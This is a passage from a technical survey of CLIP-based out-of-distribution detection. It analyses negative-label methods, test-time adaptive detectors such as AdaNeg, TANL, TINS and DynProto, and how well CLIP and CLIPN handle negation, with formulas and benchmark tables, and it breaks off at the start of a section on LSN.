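$$S(x) = \frac{A}{A + \lambda\,\dfrac{\bar N - \pi \bar P}{1-\pi}}$$

Computing this takes two samples of words:

1. For $\bar N$, they take the 12,000 WordNet words whose 100 nearest neighbours in text space are closest. The idea is that words from dense regions represent the dictionary well.
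2. For $\bar P$, nobody has a list of all the words that describe known classes, so they add a little random noise to the vectors of the known names and use the results as stand-ins.

The method sets $\pi$ to 0.5, splits the 12,000 words into 100 groups and averages the scores, as NegLabel does. FPR95 falls on all four outlier sets. It also falls with poorer dictionaries, from 48.06% to 42.78% with common English words and from 30.59% to 26.92% with a random sample of the part-of-speech list.

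It is doubtful that the subtraction causes much of this. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each coordinate, which typically changes a similarity by about 0.001 and, at a temperature of 0.01, an exponential by about 10%. The stand-ins are therefore almost copies of the known names, and $\bar P$ is close to $A/K$. Substituting this gives

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{\lambda\pi}{(1-\pi)K} + \dfrac{\lambda}{1-\pi}\cdot\dfrac{\bar N}{A}}$$

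The score depends on the image only through $\bar N/A$, as in NegLabel's ungrouped score. With a single group and a positive denominator, the subtraction would leave the order of the images, and therefore FPR95 and AUROC, practically unchanged.

Grouping makes a small difference. With 1,000 known names and $\lambda$ set to 120, the number of words in a group, the score for each group is about $1/(0.88 + 240\,\bar N/A)$. Without the correction, it would be $1/(1+120\,\bar N/A)$. Up to a constant factor, the correction has the same effect as counting every negative label about 2.3 times. This would explain why Peng and colleagues found the results stable over a wide range of $\pi$.

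Most of the gain then probably comes from the choice of words. This is surprising because the selection by density ignores the known names, and NegLabel had an FPR95 of 34.69% with random WordNet words. Running NegLabel's plain score on the same 12,000 words would show how much the correction contributes.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the error of their estimate shrinks as the samples get larger. But their bound on the error contains a factor of $e^{3/(2\tau)}$, which is about $10^{65}$ at a temperature of 0.01, so the bound is too loose to be useful for 12,000 words.

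Even this method needs the names of the known classes to compute its score. *ClusterMine* addresses the case where those names are missing and a detector has to find words for both the known classes and the outliers.

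## Can a detector improve its negatives from the images it is judging?

NegLabel and most of its successors choose their negative labels before the first test image arrives. They therefore use the same labels whether the test images show plants or fabric close-ups, and many of those labels fit neither.

*Activation Matters* (Zhang, Varma and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch for NegLabel's 10,000 labels, with ImageNet as the known classes and Places as the outliers. It averages each label's softmax probability over each group of images. A small number of labels get high probabilities on the outliers. Most get about the same probability on both groups and slightly harm detection, while some get higher probabilities on the known images and harm it much more.

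That analysis requires knowing which images are outliers. Test-time methods instead treat the detector's most confident judgements as correct and use those images to adjust the negatives for later ones. This requires no manual labelling and, for most of these methods, no training.

### AdaNeg: storing suspected outliers

In *AdaNeg* (2024), Zhang and Zhang give every known name and every negative label a small memory for image vectors, which is empty at the start. For each test image, the detector does the following:

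1. It computes NegLabel's score without grouping.
2. If the score is below 0.25, it stores the image's vector under the best-matching negative label. If the score is at least 0.75, it stores the vector under the best-matching known name. It stores nothing in between.
3. Each memory holds ten vectors. Once a memory is full, a new vector replaces the least certain one, provided that the new one is more certain.

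The two cut-offs are $\gamma - g\gamma$ and $\gamma + g(1-\gamma)$, where the threshold $\gamma$ and the gap $g$ are both 0.5 by default.

The stored vectors then adjust each label. Let $m_{i0}$ be the text vector of label $i$ and $m_{i1}, m_{i2}, \dots$ the image vectors in its memory. For a test image with vector $v$, the adapted label is

$$c_i(v) \propto \sum_{l} e^{-5.5\,(1 - v\cdot m_{il})}\, m_{il}$$

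rescaled to length 1. Stored images that resemble the test image get more weight. The detector computes NegLabel's score a second time with the adapted labels and adds a tenth of it to the original score.

The modality gap probably matters here, because two photographs are usually more similar to each other than a photograph is to a text. If the test image has a similarity of 0.7 to a stored image and 0.25 to the label's text, the stored image gets about twelve times as much weight as the text. A label with stored images will also match most photographs better than a label without any. The second score therefore mostly compares the test image with earlier test images, and the words serve to group those images.

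### TANL: choosing the words again

Test-time Activated Negative Labels (TANL), the method from *Activation Matters*, keeps the negatives as words but changes which words it uses. It maintains two queues of 300 image vectors, $Q^-$ for suspected outliers and $Q^+$ for confidently known images. The activation of a word $w$ on a queue $Q$ is its average softmax probability when it competes with all the known names and all 70,000 candidate words:

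$$A(Q, w) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \frac{e^{s_w(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{corpus}} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

For each batch of test images, TANL then takes these steps:

1. Score the batch with the current labels and pick out the confident images, using the same kind of cut-offs as AdaNeg but a gap of 0.2.
2. Rank every candidate word by $A(Q^-, w) - A(Q^+, w)$. Each activation is a blend of 95% from the queue and 5% from the confident images in the current batch.
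3. Use the top 1,000 words as negative labels and score the batch again.
4. Add the confident images to the queues and drop the oldest entries.

$Q^+$ starts with text vectors of known names, and $Q^-$ starts with images of random noise. The method updates the threshold $\gamma$ to split up to 20,000 recent scores into two groups with the least variation within each.

The final score gives more weight to higher-ranked words. With $P$ as the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the known names, it is

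$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{m=1}^{1000} \frac{P}{P + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The first word appears in all 1,000 terms and the last in only one.

When the outliers come from Textures, TANL's top words are "grating", "polka dot" and "pothole", and for iNaturalist they include "western poison oak" and "blue-eyed grass". With a plain softmax, TANL's selection has an average FPR95 of 12.91% on the standard ImageNet test, and the ranked score lowers it to 9.81%. Both beat the 14.69% that Jiang and colleagues got with the true names of the outlier classes. A true name can also match known images, whereas TANL searches for words that match the suspected outliers but not the known images.

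The detector still needs suitable words to choose from, and CLIP has to be able to match them to images. Zhang and colleagues name medicine as a field where WordNet lacks the terms and CLIP has limited ability to interpret the images. With chest X-rays as the known images, TANL accepted 39.06% of CT scans as known, though NegLabel and AdaNeg accepted all of them.

### TINS: keeping learned negatives away from the known classes

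A detector's confident judgements are sometimes wrong. If it mistakes an unusual photograph of a husky for an outlier and learns from that image, it gains a negative that matches huskies. *TINS* is mainly an attempt to prevent this.

TINS starts with 2,000 words, chosen by their distance to known images as in InterNeg. When an image scores below 0.3, TINS learns a new text vector for it. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the noun in "a photo of ..." and spends 30 optimisation steps moving the resulting text vector $t$ towards the image vector $v$ and away from the known classes. The loss is

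$$1 - \cos(t, v) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big(1 + \cos(t, \mu_c)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average image vector of known class $c$, from 16 training images. TINS is therefore not zero-shot.

The second term does less than it seems to. If all the vectors have length 1 and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_c$, the loss equals

$$1 + \lambda - t\cdot(v - \lambda\bar\mu)$$

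So the target for the learned vector is the image minus 0.3 times the average known image. This moves the vector away from what the known classes have in common, but not from huskies specifically. To cover individual classes, TINS also applies InterNeg's qualifying test to $t$, which compares it with each class's name.

TINS keeps up to 2,000 learned vectors, favoring those with the lowest average similarity to the known classes, and moves displaced vectors to a buffer. When the buffer is full, TINS combines the better half of it with the current vectors and draws a new set at random, so that old negatives don't permanently block new ones.

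The ablation shows that separation from the known classes isn't the largest part of the gain.

| Version of TINS | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Learned negatives in one softmax | 44.32% |
| With groups | 24.00% |
| With groups and random mixing | 9.87% |
| With groups, mixing and the separation term | 6.68% |
| The same, with the buffer | 6.72% |

The first result is no better than MCM's. One cause is the bank-size effect, since early and late images are scored against lists of different lengths but with the same threshold. TINS therefore averages the negatives within each group instead of summing them, so the total no longer grows with the list. Random mixing spreads the learned negatives over all the groups. Without it, they would be concentrated in a few groups, and averaging over the groups would reduce the weight of their matches.

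On one graphics card, increasing the number of optimisation steps from 0 to 40 cut TINS's speed from 263 to 105 images per second.

Other methods also create new text negatives during testing. *ANTS* (2026) has a multimodal language model describe stored test images suspected of being outliers. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates text and image negatives together.

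### DynProto: negatives without words

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop the negative words altogether in *DynProto*. They observed that outliers a model mistakes for the same known class tend to look alike. An easy outlier can therefore help catch a harder one that resembles it.

DynProto keeps a queue of up to 30 image vectors for each known class. A suspicious image goes into the queue of the class it best matches. A clustering algorithm groups similar images within each queue, and the average of each group's vectors becomes a negative. The known classes are also represented by average image vectors, computed from the training set. The score is NegLabel's softmax share, computed with both sets of averages instead of text and with the negatives counted five times. For the first five batches, MCM's score determines which images are suspicious. After that, DynProto uses its own score, with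 a threshold that it recalculates for each batch.

DynProto does not rely on words, which helps most where word-based detection works poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as outliers, its FPR95 was 0.03%, against 81.20% for NegLabel in the same comparison. DynProto also works with image models that have no text encoder.

### Results

All of these results use CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The near outliers come from NINCO and SSB-hard, which has about 49,000 images from classes similar to ImageNet's.

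| Method | Uses images of the known classes | Standard test, FPR95 | AUROC | Near outliers, FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | no | 25.40% | 94.21% | 69.45% | 75.18% |
| AdaNeg | no | 18.92% | 96.66% | 67.51% | 76.70% |
| TANL | no | 9.81% | 97.97% | 60.06% | 84.53% |
| TINS | 16 per class | 6.72% | 98.51% | 57.88% | 82.65% |
| DynProto | training set | 9.52% | 97.78% | 44.28% | 85.53% |

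Near outliers remain difficult. TINS accepts about 7% of the standard outliers but 58% of the near ones. DynProto does much better on near outliers, mainly because its FPR95 is 37.51% on SSB-hard, compared with 51.04% on NINCO. The other three adaptive methods do worse on SSB-hard than on NINCO. SSB-hard is large enough to make up about half of the stream, which gives DynProto many outliers to learn from.

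The gains also seem to depend on the outliers having something in common. AdaNeg, TANL and TINS improve greatly on plants and textures, but none of them beats plain NegLabel on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. NegLabel's FPR95 there is 28.62% in the comparison by Ansari and colleagues, while TINS has 28.68%, AdaNeg 29.81% and TANL 39.95%, 11 points worse than NegLabel.

### When a wrong judgement feeds itself

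AdaNeg uses NegLabel's fixed score to decide which images to store, which gives it some protection against runaway errors. A wrongly stored image can distort later scores, but it can't cause more wrong images to be stored. The other three methods use their adapted scores for this decision, so errors can compound, but so can correct judgements. When Zhang and colleagues stopped TANL from using its improved labels to choose the confident images, FPR95 on near outliers rose from 60.06% to 63.00%.

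Another test gave TANL a bad start by deliberately misfiling some of the first batch of 256 images, with SSB-hard as the outliers. TANL did worse than NegLabel only when more than 80% were misfiled. This suggests that TANL can tolerate early errors, which soon disappear because the queues discard their oldest entries. But if the detector misjudged a known class throughout the stream, new errors would keep entering the queue, and none of the four papers plants errors of that kind. The closest test for DynProto filled its queues beforehand with suspicious-looking crops of known images, which raised the average FPR95 over the six outlier sets from 21.10% to 22.53%.

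TINS has a further loop because it scores a suspected image again after learning from it, and may then compare the image with a negative fitted to that same image. FPR95 can miss the resulting harm to known images. Its threshold already rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of them, so lowering their scores further doesn't change the result.

### The order of the images

The default experiments shuffle known images and outliers together. Zhang and Zhang tested only three shuffles, which changed AdaNeg's AUROC by 0.05 points. The papers on TANL and TINS also include the two extreme orders.

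| FPR95 on the standard test | Shuffled | Known images first | Outliers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANL | 9.81% | 16.47% | 16.73% |
| TINS | 6.72% | 3.55% | 5.57% |

TANL loses much of its advantage in both cases, and on Places it does slightly worse than NegLabel when the outliers come first. TINS improves, which *TINS* presents as robustness, but the order of the images is a likelier explanation. If all the known images come first, the detector judges them before it has learned any negatives from real outliers, and it judges the outliers as the list fills with negatives that fit them. This difference in the list helps to separate the two groups, which would not happen in a mixed stream.

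In a gentler test, the four outlier sets appear one after another and the memory isn't cleared between them. TANL's average FPR95 stayed between 9.99% and 10.68% across orders. (Zhang and colleagues print 11.68% for one order, but its four results average 10.68%.) TINS had 7.54% to 10.40% with its buffer and 13.23% to 14.92% without it, so the buffer helps here, though it has no effect on the default test. For DynProto, Wu and colleagues found that discarding the oldest entries works better than keeping the most suspicious ones, which fill the queues early and then block new kinds of outlier. They didn't test the two extreme orders.

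### The share of outliers and the length of the stream

Rare outliers are a more serious problem. Suppose a detector stores 2% of known images and 60% of outliers as suspected outliers. With equal numbers of both, about 3% of the stored images are known images. With 1,000 known images per outlier, about 97% are. The standard test doesn't show this problem because at least a tenth of the images in each stream are outliers.

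Zhang and Zhang varied the share with SUN as the outliers:

| Known images per outlier | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
| 10 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

The proposed remedy is an adaptive gap. The detector estimates the share of known images among its recent confident judgements, then becomes stricter about storing images from whichever group is rarer, known images or outliers. If 90% appear to be known, an image must score below 0.05 instead of 0.25 to count as a suspected outlier.

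DynProto fails more severely, with an FPR95 of 67.00% against 44.43% for NegLabel when the outliers come from Textures and there are 500 known images for each outlier. At that ratio, a batch of 512 images contains about one outlier, so setting the threshold by splitting the scores into two groups mostly splits the known images. Adding images of random noise to the stream reduced FPR95 to 39.00%, because their low scores pull the threshold down. TINS's FPR95 on SUN rose from 2.47% with equal numbers of known images and outliers to 12.22% with 50 known images per outlier, the highest ratio tested. TANL sets its threshold by a similar rule but has not been tested with unequal numbers.

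Short streams seem to be less of a problem. AdaNeg's FPR95 on SUN was 10.12% with 900 images and 9.50% with 90,000, while NegLabel's stayed near 20.5%. On SSB-hard, TANL already outperformed NegLabel with fewer than 1,000 images, and its performance levelled off at around 10,000. The papers on TINS and DynProto don't vary the length of the stream.

### Why these scores are not comparable with NegLabel's

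NegLabel gives an image the same score whatever else is in the test, whereas an adaptive detector's score depends on the images before it and, in TANL's case, also on the rest of the batch. FPR95 applies a single threshold to all the scores, even though the detector kept changing as it produced them. That threshold is chosen after the stream has ended, but in actual use it has to be set in advance.

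The standard test also favours adaptation. It presents one outlier collection at a time, and by default the memory resets before each one, so the four results come from four differently adapted detectors, whereas NegLabel uses the same list of negative labels for all four.

The results on Places suggest that these detectors partly learn to recognise which collection an image comes from. TINS accepts only 12.73% of Places images, although, judging by Bitterwolf and colleagues' check, more than half probably contain a known object. TINS must therefore reject most of the images that contain one, and the benchmark counts those rejections as correct. A better test of what a detector has learned would be to freeze it after one stream and run it on new outliers from a different source, but none of the four papers does this.

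For someone judging a single photograph, the relevant results are still those from fixed lists of negatives, because the detector has no stream of images to learn from.

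## Can CLIP be taught what "no" means?

A negative label helps only if it matches the outlier. A text meaning "not a dog" would avoid that problem, because it is true of every image without a dog. With one such text per known class, nobody would have to guess what the outliers will be. But this requires a text encoder that distinguishes "a photo without a dog" from "a photo of a dog", and CLIP's text encoder barely does.

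### How plain CLIP handles negation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP understands "no" in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*. They measured the similarity of CIFAR-10's dog photographs to texts for "dog", "cat", "no dog" and "no cat". The photographs should match "dog" and "no cat" better than "cat" and "no dog", but with plain CLIP the four sets of similarities overlapped.

In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to classify images from eight datasets with the prompt "this is not a photo of a ..." instead of "this is a photo of a ...". Accuracy changed by an average of 0.98 points. If CLIP understood "not", accuracy would have collapsed, because "this is not a photo of a dog" would fit a dog photograph worse than the same prompt with any other class.

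*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a larger test with 79,000 examples. In one part, the model picks the correct caption for an image from four options, so guessing gives 25%. On photographs from VOC2007, which has 20 object classes, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was present, and 3% when it mentioned only what was absent. The second result is far below chance because a wrong caption can deny an object that is in the picture. If a model ignores "not", "this image does not include a dog" is an excellent match for a picture of a dog.

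Larger CLIP models and SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, did no better. Models that generate text have a milder form of the problem. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that Qwen3VL-8B answered 70.6% of negated questions about images correctly, and 75.5% when the prompt included a strategy for that type of question.

One likely cause is the training data. *Know-Thy-Not*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), cites a finding from *Know "No" Better* (2025) that only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M contain a negation word. Contrastive training also does little to teach CLIP what such words mean, because a batch will hardly ever contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

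CLIP's text encoder represents whether a caption is negated, though not necessarily what is being negated. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using the encoder's internal vectors. The classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer. Shifting the internal vectors in the direction the classifier had found raised the share of simple negated searches with a correct first result from 44.9% to 54.3%. CLIP can therefore make some use of negation without retraining, but it still gets almost half of these simple searches wrong.

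### CLIPN's second text encoder

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder to CLIP for negated texts. This "no" encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and is then trained, while CLIP's original image and text encoders stay unchanged.

CLIPN's "no" text encoder takes ordinary captions with a negation in front, such as "a photo without ..." or "a photo not containing ...". The better version replaces the negation words with 16 vectors that are learned along with the encoder. Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, for ten passes in batches of 2,048. The training uses no images chosen for the known classes, so CLIPN is usually counted as zero-shot. Later methods tune negative prompts on labelled images of the known classes.

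Let $f_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $g_j$ the ordinary vector of caption $j$, and $g_j^{\text{no}}$ the "no" encoder's vector for the negated caption, all of length 1. The "no" probability compares the two texts:

$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f_i\cdot g_j/\tau} + e^{f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

In CLIPN the temperature $\tau$ is also learned. The first loss asks for a low "no" probability when the caption belongs to the image and a high one for every other caption in the batch:

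$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-p_{ii}^{\text{no}}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p_{ij}^{\text{no}}$$

If a batch contains a photograph of a dog on a beach and another of a teapot, the dog photograph should match "no teapot" better than "teapot", and "dog on a beach" better than its negation.

The second loss pushes each caption and its negation apart:

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2 - \lVert g_i - g_i^{\text{no}}\rVert\big)$$

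Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so $L_2$ is zero when every negation is the exact opposite of its caption. (The published formula has a misplaced bracket, which subtracts the whole sum from a single 2. A batch of 2,048 perfectly opposed pairs would then give about −2, although Wang and colleagues say it gives 0. The slip changes the loss only by a constant, so it makes no difference to training.)

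Reaching zero on the second loss would actually ruin the detector. If $g_j^{\text{no}} = -g_j$, the "no" probability becomes

$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2 f_i\cdot g_j/\tau}}$$

which is below one half whenever the ordinary similarity is positive. CLIP's similarities are usually positive even for mismatched pairs, so the "no" text would lose to the ordinary text almost every time. The first loss prevents this by pulling the negated texts towards the images they don't describe. The second loss is useful only as a partial push.

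*Is CLIP ideal?*, by Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), also arrives at the opposite vector. It lists conditions that an ideal CLIP would have to meet and proves that some of them force "not x" to be the exact opposite of "x". Another condition is that "not x" and "not y" should be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, since most things are neither. Exact opposites can't satisfy this, because $(-x)\cdot(-y) = x\cdot y$. This result doesn't constrain CLIPN in the same way, since CLIPN compares two texts and doesn't need one vector to represent the whole meaning of "not x".

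### Two rules for rejecting an image

As a detector, CLIPN uses two texts for each known class, one ordinary and one negated. The usual softmax over the ordinary texts gives the class probabilities $p_j$. Each class also has a "no" probability $p_j^{\text{no}}$.

Wang and colleagues propose two rules. *Competing-to-win* looks only at the most probable class and rejects the image if that class's "no" probability is above one half. *Agreeing-to-differ* creates an extra, unknown class with probability

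$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(1-p_j^{\text{no}}\big)\,p_j = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,p_j^{\text{no}}$$

and rejects the image if this exceeds the highest class probability. The second form, which follows because the $p_j$ add up to 1, shows that it is an average of the "no" probabilities, weighted by how plausible each class is.

Take three known classes.

| | Cow | Cat | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
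| Class probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "No" probability | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Competing-to-win rejects the image because the "no" probability for cow is 0.6. For agreeing-to-differ, the unknown class gets $0.42 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.67$, just below 0.7, so it accepts the image as a cow. (Wang and colleagues also describe this rule as shrinking the class probabilities. The shrunken value for cow would be $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, and a comparison with that would reject the image, but their formula uses the original 0.7.)

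Agreeing-to-differ also rejects images more readily when CLIP gives no class a high probability. If the most likely of 1,000 classes has a probability of only 0.1, an average "no" probability of 0.15 is enough to reject the image, even if the image fits every class's standard prompt much better than its "no" prompt.

Neither rule requires anyone to choose a threshold. The benchmark figures don't measure how well the rules' decisions work, because FPR95 and AUROC are computed only from the underlying scores, $1-p_j^{\text{no}}$ for the top class and $1-p_{\text{unknown}}$.

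### Results

The table shows FPR95 on the standard ImageNet test with ViT-B/16, except for the last row.

| Outlier set | MCM | CLIPN, competing-to-win | CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 28.58% | 23.94% | 1.91% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 31.64% | 26.17% | 20.53% |
| Places | 44.69% | 37.55% | 33.45% | 35.59% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 56.59% | 40.83% | 43.56% |
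| Average | 42.74% | 38.59% | 31.10% | 25.40% |
| Average AUROC | 90.77% | 86.35% | 93.10% | 94.21% |

CLIPN with agreeing-to-differ improves on MCM on every dataset. NegLabel has the better average, but its lead comes from iNaturalist and SUN, and CLIPN does slightly better on Places and Textures. Jiang and colleagues swap CLIPN's Places and Textures results in their comparison, which makes NegLabel look better than CLIPN on Places and much worse on Textures. The two methods also start from different pretrained weights, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence about negation.

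CLIPN depends more on the encoder. With the coarser ViT-B/32, its average FPR95 rises to 40.07%, while NegLabel's rises only to 27.92%.

On small images, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, CLIPN reached an AUROC of 88.06%, compared with 77.83% for the highest softmax probability. Fort and colleagues got 94.68% on the same pair of datasets by adding the true outlier names, though they used a different CLIP model. CLIPN therefore seems to get much of the benefit of outlier names without using any.

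Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method. These results are AUROC with ViT-B/16.

| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing-to-differ, full method | 95.27% | 93.93% | 92.28% | 90.93% | 93.10% |
| Without the text-opposite loss | 93.08% | 91.61% | 89.83% | 89.52% | 91.01% |
| Hand-written "no" prompts | 92.75% | 91.55% | 89.65% | 92.15% | 91.53% |
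| Competing-to-win, full method | 90.88% | 89.38% | 86.85% | 78.28% | 86.35% |
| Competing-to-win, hand-written prompts | 84.05% | 82.53% | 79.99% | 77.62% | 81.05% |

The choice of rule matters most. Competing-to-win relies on a single negated text, so one badly placed vector can spoil the decision, while agreeing-to-differ uses an average that can draw on every plausible class. This probably also explains why the learned prompts add 5.3 points under competing-to-win and only 1.6 under agreeing-to-differ. On Textures, the hand-written prompts do better than the learned ones under agreeing-to-differ.

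### Negation, or a boundary around each class?

These results show that CLIPN is a useful detector, but they don't show that its "no" encoder has learned negation. The encoder may instead have learned how similar an image must be to a class to count as a member.

The formula for the "no" probability can be read that way. It is above one half exactly when

$$f\cdot\big(g_j^{\text{no}} - g_j\big) > 0$$

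so each class has a flat boundary in CLIP's space, with accepted images on one side and rejected ones on the other. A softmax over the known classes lacks such a boundary, so in the earlier example it could not tell an outlier with a similarity of 0.22 to the first class from a member with 0.32. If that class's negated text has a similarity of 0.27 to both images, it beats 0.22 and loses to 0.32. At a temperature of 0.01, the "no" probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007.

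CLIPN's training task also teaches the model to tell whether a caption was written for a given image or for another one, more than it teaches negation. The loss treats the negation of every other caption in the batch as a correct match for the image. If two of the 2,048 images in a batch show a dog on a beach, the loss trains each to match the negation of the other's caption, although that negation is false. An image's own caption carries the same total weight as all the others together, so the loss is smallest when $1-p^{\text{no}}$ equals the probability that the caption belongs to the image, assuming even prior odds.

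The "no" encoder receives only negated texts, so it never has to distinguish "with" from "without" and could do its task while ignoring the negation words. The learned prompts, which contain no negation words, work better on average than the hand-written ones. Singh and colleagues describe CLIPN as learning yes and no for simple prompt templates, and they aim more broadly to handle negation within a full description.

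There is also some evidence that CLIPN did learn what "no" means. After training, its similarities for the dog photographs separate, which they did not in plain CLIP. (Wang and colleagues write that the similarity to "no cat" is lower, but by their own account it should be high, so they probably meant "no dog".) The "no" vectors must also depend on the class being negated, or they could not set useful boundaries for 1,000 different classes. And CLIPN learned from web captions rather than ImageNet's class list, so it has picked up a general way of turning a description into a test for its absence, which is close to what "no" means for a single noun.

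A phrase such as "a kitchen with no toaster", which affirms one thing and denies another, would distinguish the two readings. CLIPN's prompts negate the whole caption, and its mismatched pairs are mostly unrelated images, so its training rarely includes a kitchen that differs only in lacking a toaster. The dog test can't settle the question either, because the first loss trains the model to match a dog photograph to "no cat". On balance, the boundary reading fits better. A more direct test would be to train the "no" encoder on captions without negation and see whether detection gets worse.

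### What other repairs suggest

Work on negation outside outlier detection gives two further reasons to favour that reading. The first is that a model trained on negated captions can learn to react to the word "no" without understanding it. Singh and colleagues built CC-Neg, a set of 228,246 images that each have a true caption and a negated version, and fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on most of it. On held-out images, their model, CoN-CLIP, scored the true caption higher 99.70% of the time, compared with 65.70% for CLIP. But the negated caption in CC-Neg is always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by penalising any text containing "no".

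Something like this seems to have happened. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gives negated captions nearly the same embedding whatever object they negate, and Sammani and colleagues found that it returns unrelated images for negated searches. *Not Just What's There* (2026) finds that CoN-CLIP's success on CC-Neg does not carry over to NegBench's questions. According to *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), CoN-CLIP and the model from *Know "No" Better* each do well on only one type of negation task.

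Fine-tuning on more varied captions helps CLIP handle negation. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions that mention absent objects, and fine-tuning on them raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%. The gain in image search is harder to attribute to the negated captions. Fine-tuning on the original captions alone raised the share of negated searches with the right image among the first five results from 48.0% to 54.5%, while a version of the new data without multiple-choice captions raised it to 57.8%. Sammani and colleagues point out that the benchmark accepts only one image per query even when several satisfy it, so these search scores understate every model's performance.

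The other reason is that the best repairs don't teach CLIP negation at all. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) split each caption into what it affirms and what it denies, and ask the unchanged CLIP about each part in affirmative words. If $e$ is the evidence that the denied object is present and $c$ is a reference level, a caption that only says "no chair" gets the score

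$$2c - e$$

which is high when there is little sign of a chair. On the COCO questions whose correct answer only denies something, introducing this score raised accuracy from 0.1% to 68.1%. The word "no" never has to affect a text vector. A cut-off on ordinary similarity, used in reverse, is enough. *SpaceVLM* (2025) supports the same idea, reporting that a single similarity threshold can often decide whether a vector belongs to a concept's region.

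Pokhrel and colleagues compare the repairs on NegBench's multiple-choice questions. All the models use ViT-B/32.

| Method | Pretraining data | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OpenAI's | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | OpenAI's | 24.4% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning by Alhamoud and colleagues | OpenAI's | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| Pokhrel and colleagues, options scored separately | OpenAI's | 70.3% | 81.0% |
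| Pokhrel and colleagues, options scored together | OpenAI's | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| CLIP | LAION-2B | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | LAION-2B | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| Pokhrel and colleagues, options scored together | LAION-2B | 82.4% | 93.0% |

Scoring the options together lets the method use the other captions to narrow down what the question is about, so the separate scores better indicate how well it would judge a single "no" text. The comparison does not include CLIPN, which starts from LAION-2B weights.

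Kim and colleagues' method also checks the image for the denied object and subtracts a penalty if it seems to be there. They argue that with a single text vector, the best possible result is a score that the denied object doesn't affect. In their simplified model, an image with a car and a traffic light differs from one with only a car by an amount $\alpha > 0$ along a "traffic light" direction. If the query "a car but no traffic light" has component $\beta$ in that direction, the car-only image scores higher by $-\alpha\beta$, so $\beta$ must be negative for the query to favor that image. Training on matching pairs doesn't make $\beta$ negative, because the matching images contain no traffic light and therefore have no component in that direction.

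This explains well why ordinary training fails, but Kim and colleagues go too far in treating it as a limit on single vectors. Subtracting more than the query's whole traffic-light component would make $\beta$ negative, and in their own model the resulting vector would rank the two images correctly. CLIPN's difference vector $g_j - g_j^{\text{no}}$ can do the equivalent for a known class, because CLIPN's first loss pushes an image away from the negation of its own caption.

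Reversing the evidence for an object works only when the text denies that the object is present. Pokhrel and colleagues note that detecting a bowl doesn't show whether the fruit is in it, and detecting a skier doesn't show whether the skier is looking at the camera. Weak evidence can also mean that an object is small or hidden rather than absent. An outlier detector only has to decide whether an image shows a known class, so it avoids the first problem. But a known object that is small or partly hidden may still end up on the wrong side of its class's boundary.

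## What do negative prompts learn from labelled images?

CLIPN learned its negations from about three million captions and needed a second text encoder. Negative prompt tuning requires much less training. It leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and uses labelled images of the known classes to learn only a few input vectors for the text encoder.

The technique comes from CoOp, a method for improving classification. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a short series of learnable vectors, often 16, and adjusts them until CLIP classifies the training images as well as possible. The result is a positive prompt, usually shared by all the classes. A negative prompt has the same form but should match images that don't show the class. Since the training set contains no outliers, its only examples of "not a dog" are images of other known classes, such as cats and teapots.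 A negative prompt learned from these might not match an outlier such as a fern.

### LSN: separate negatives for each class

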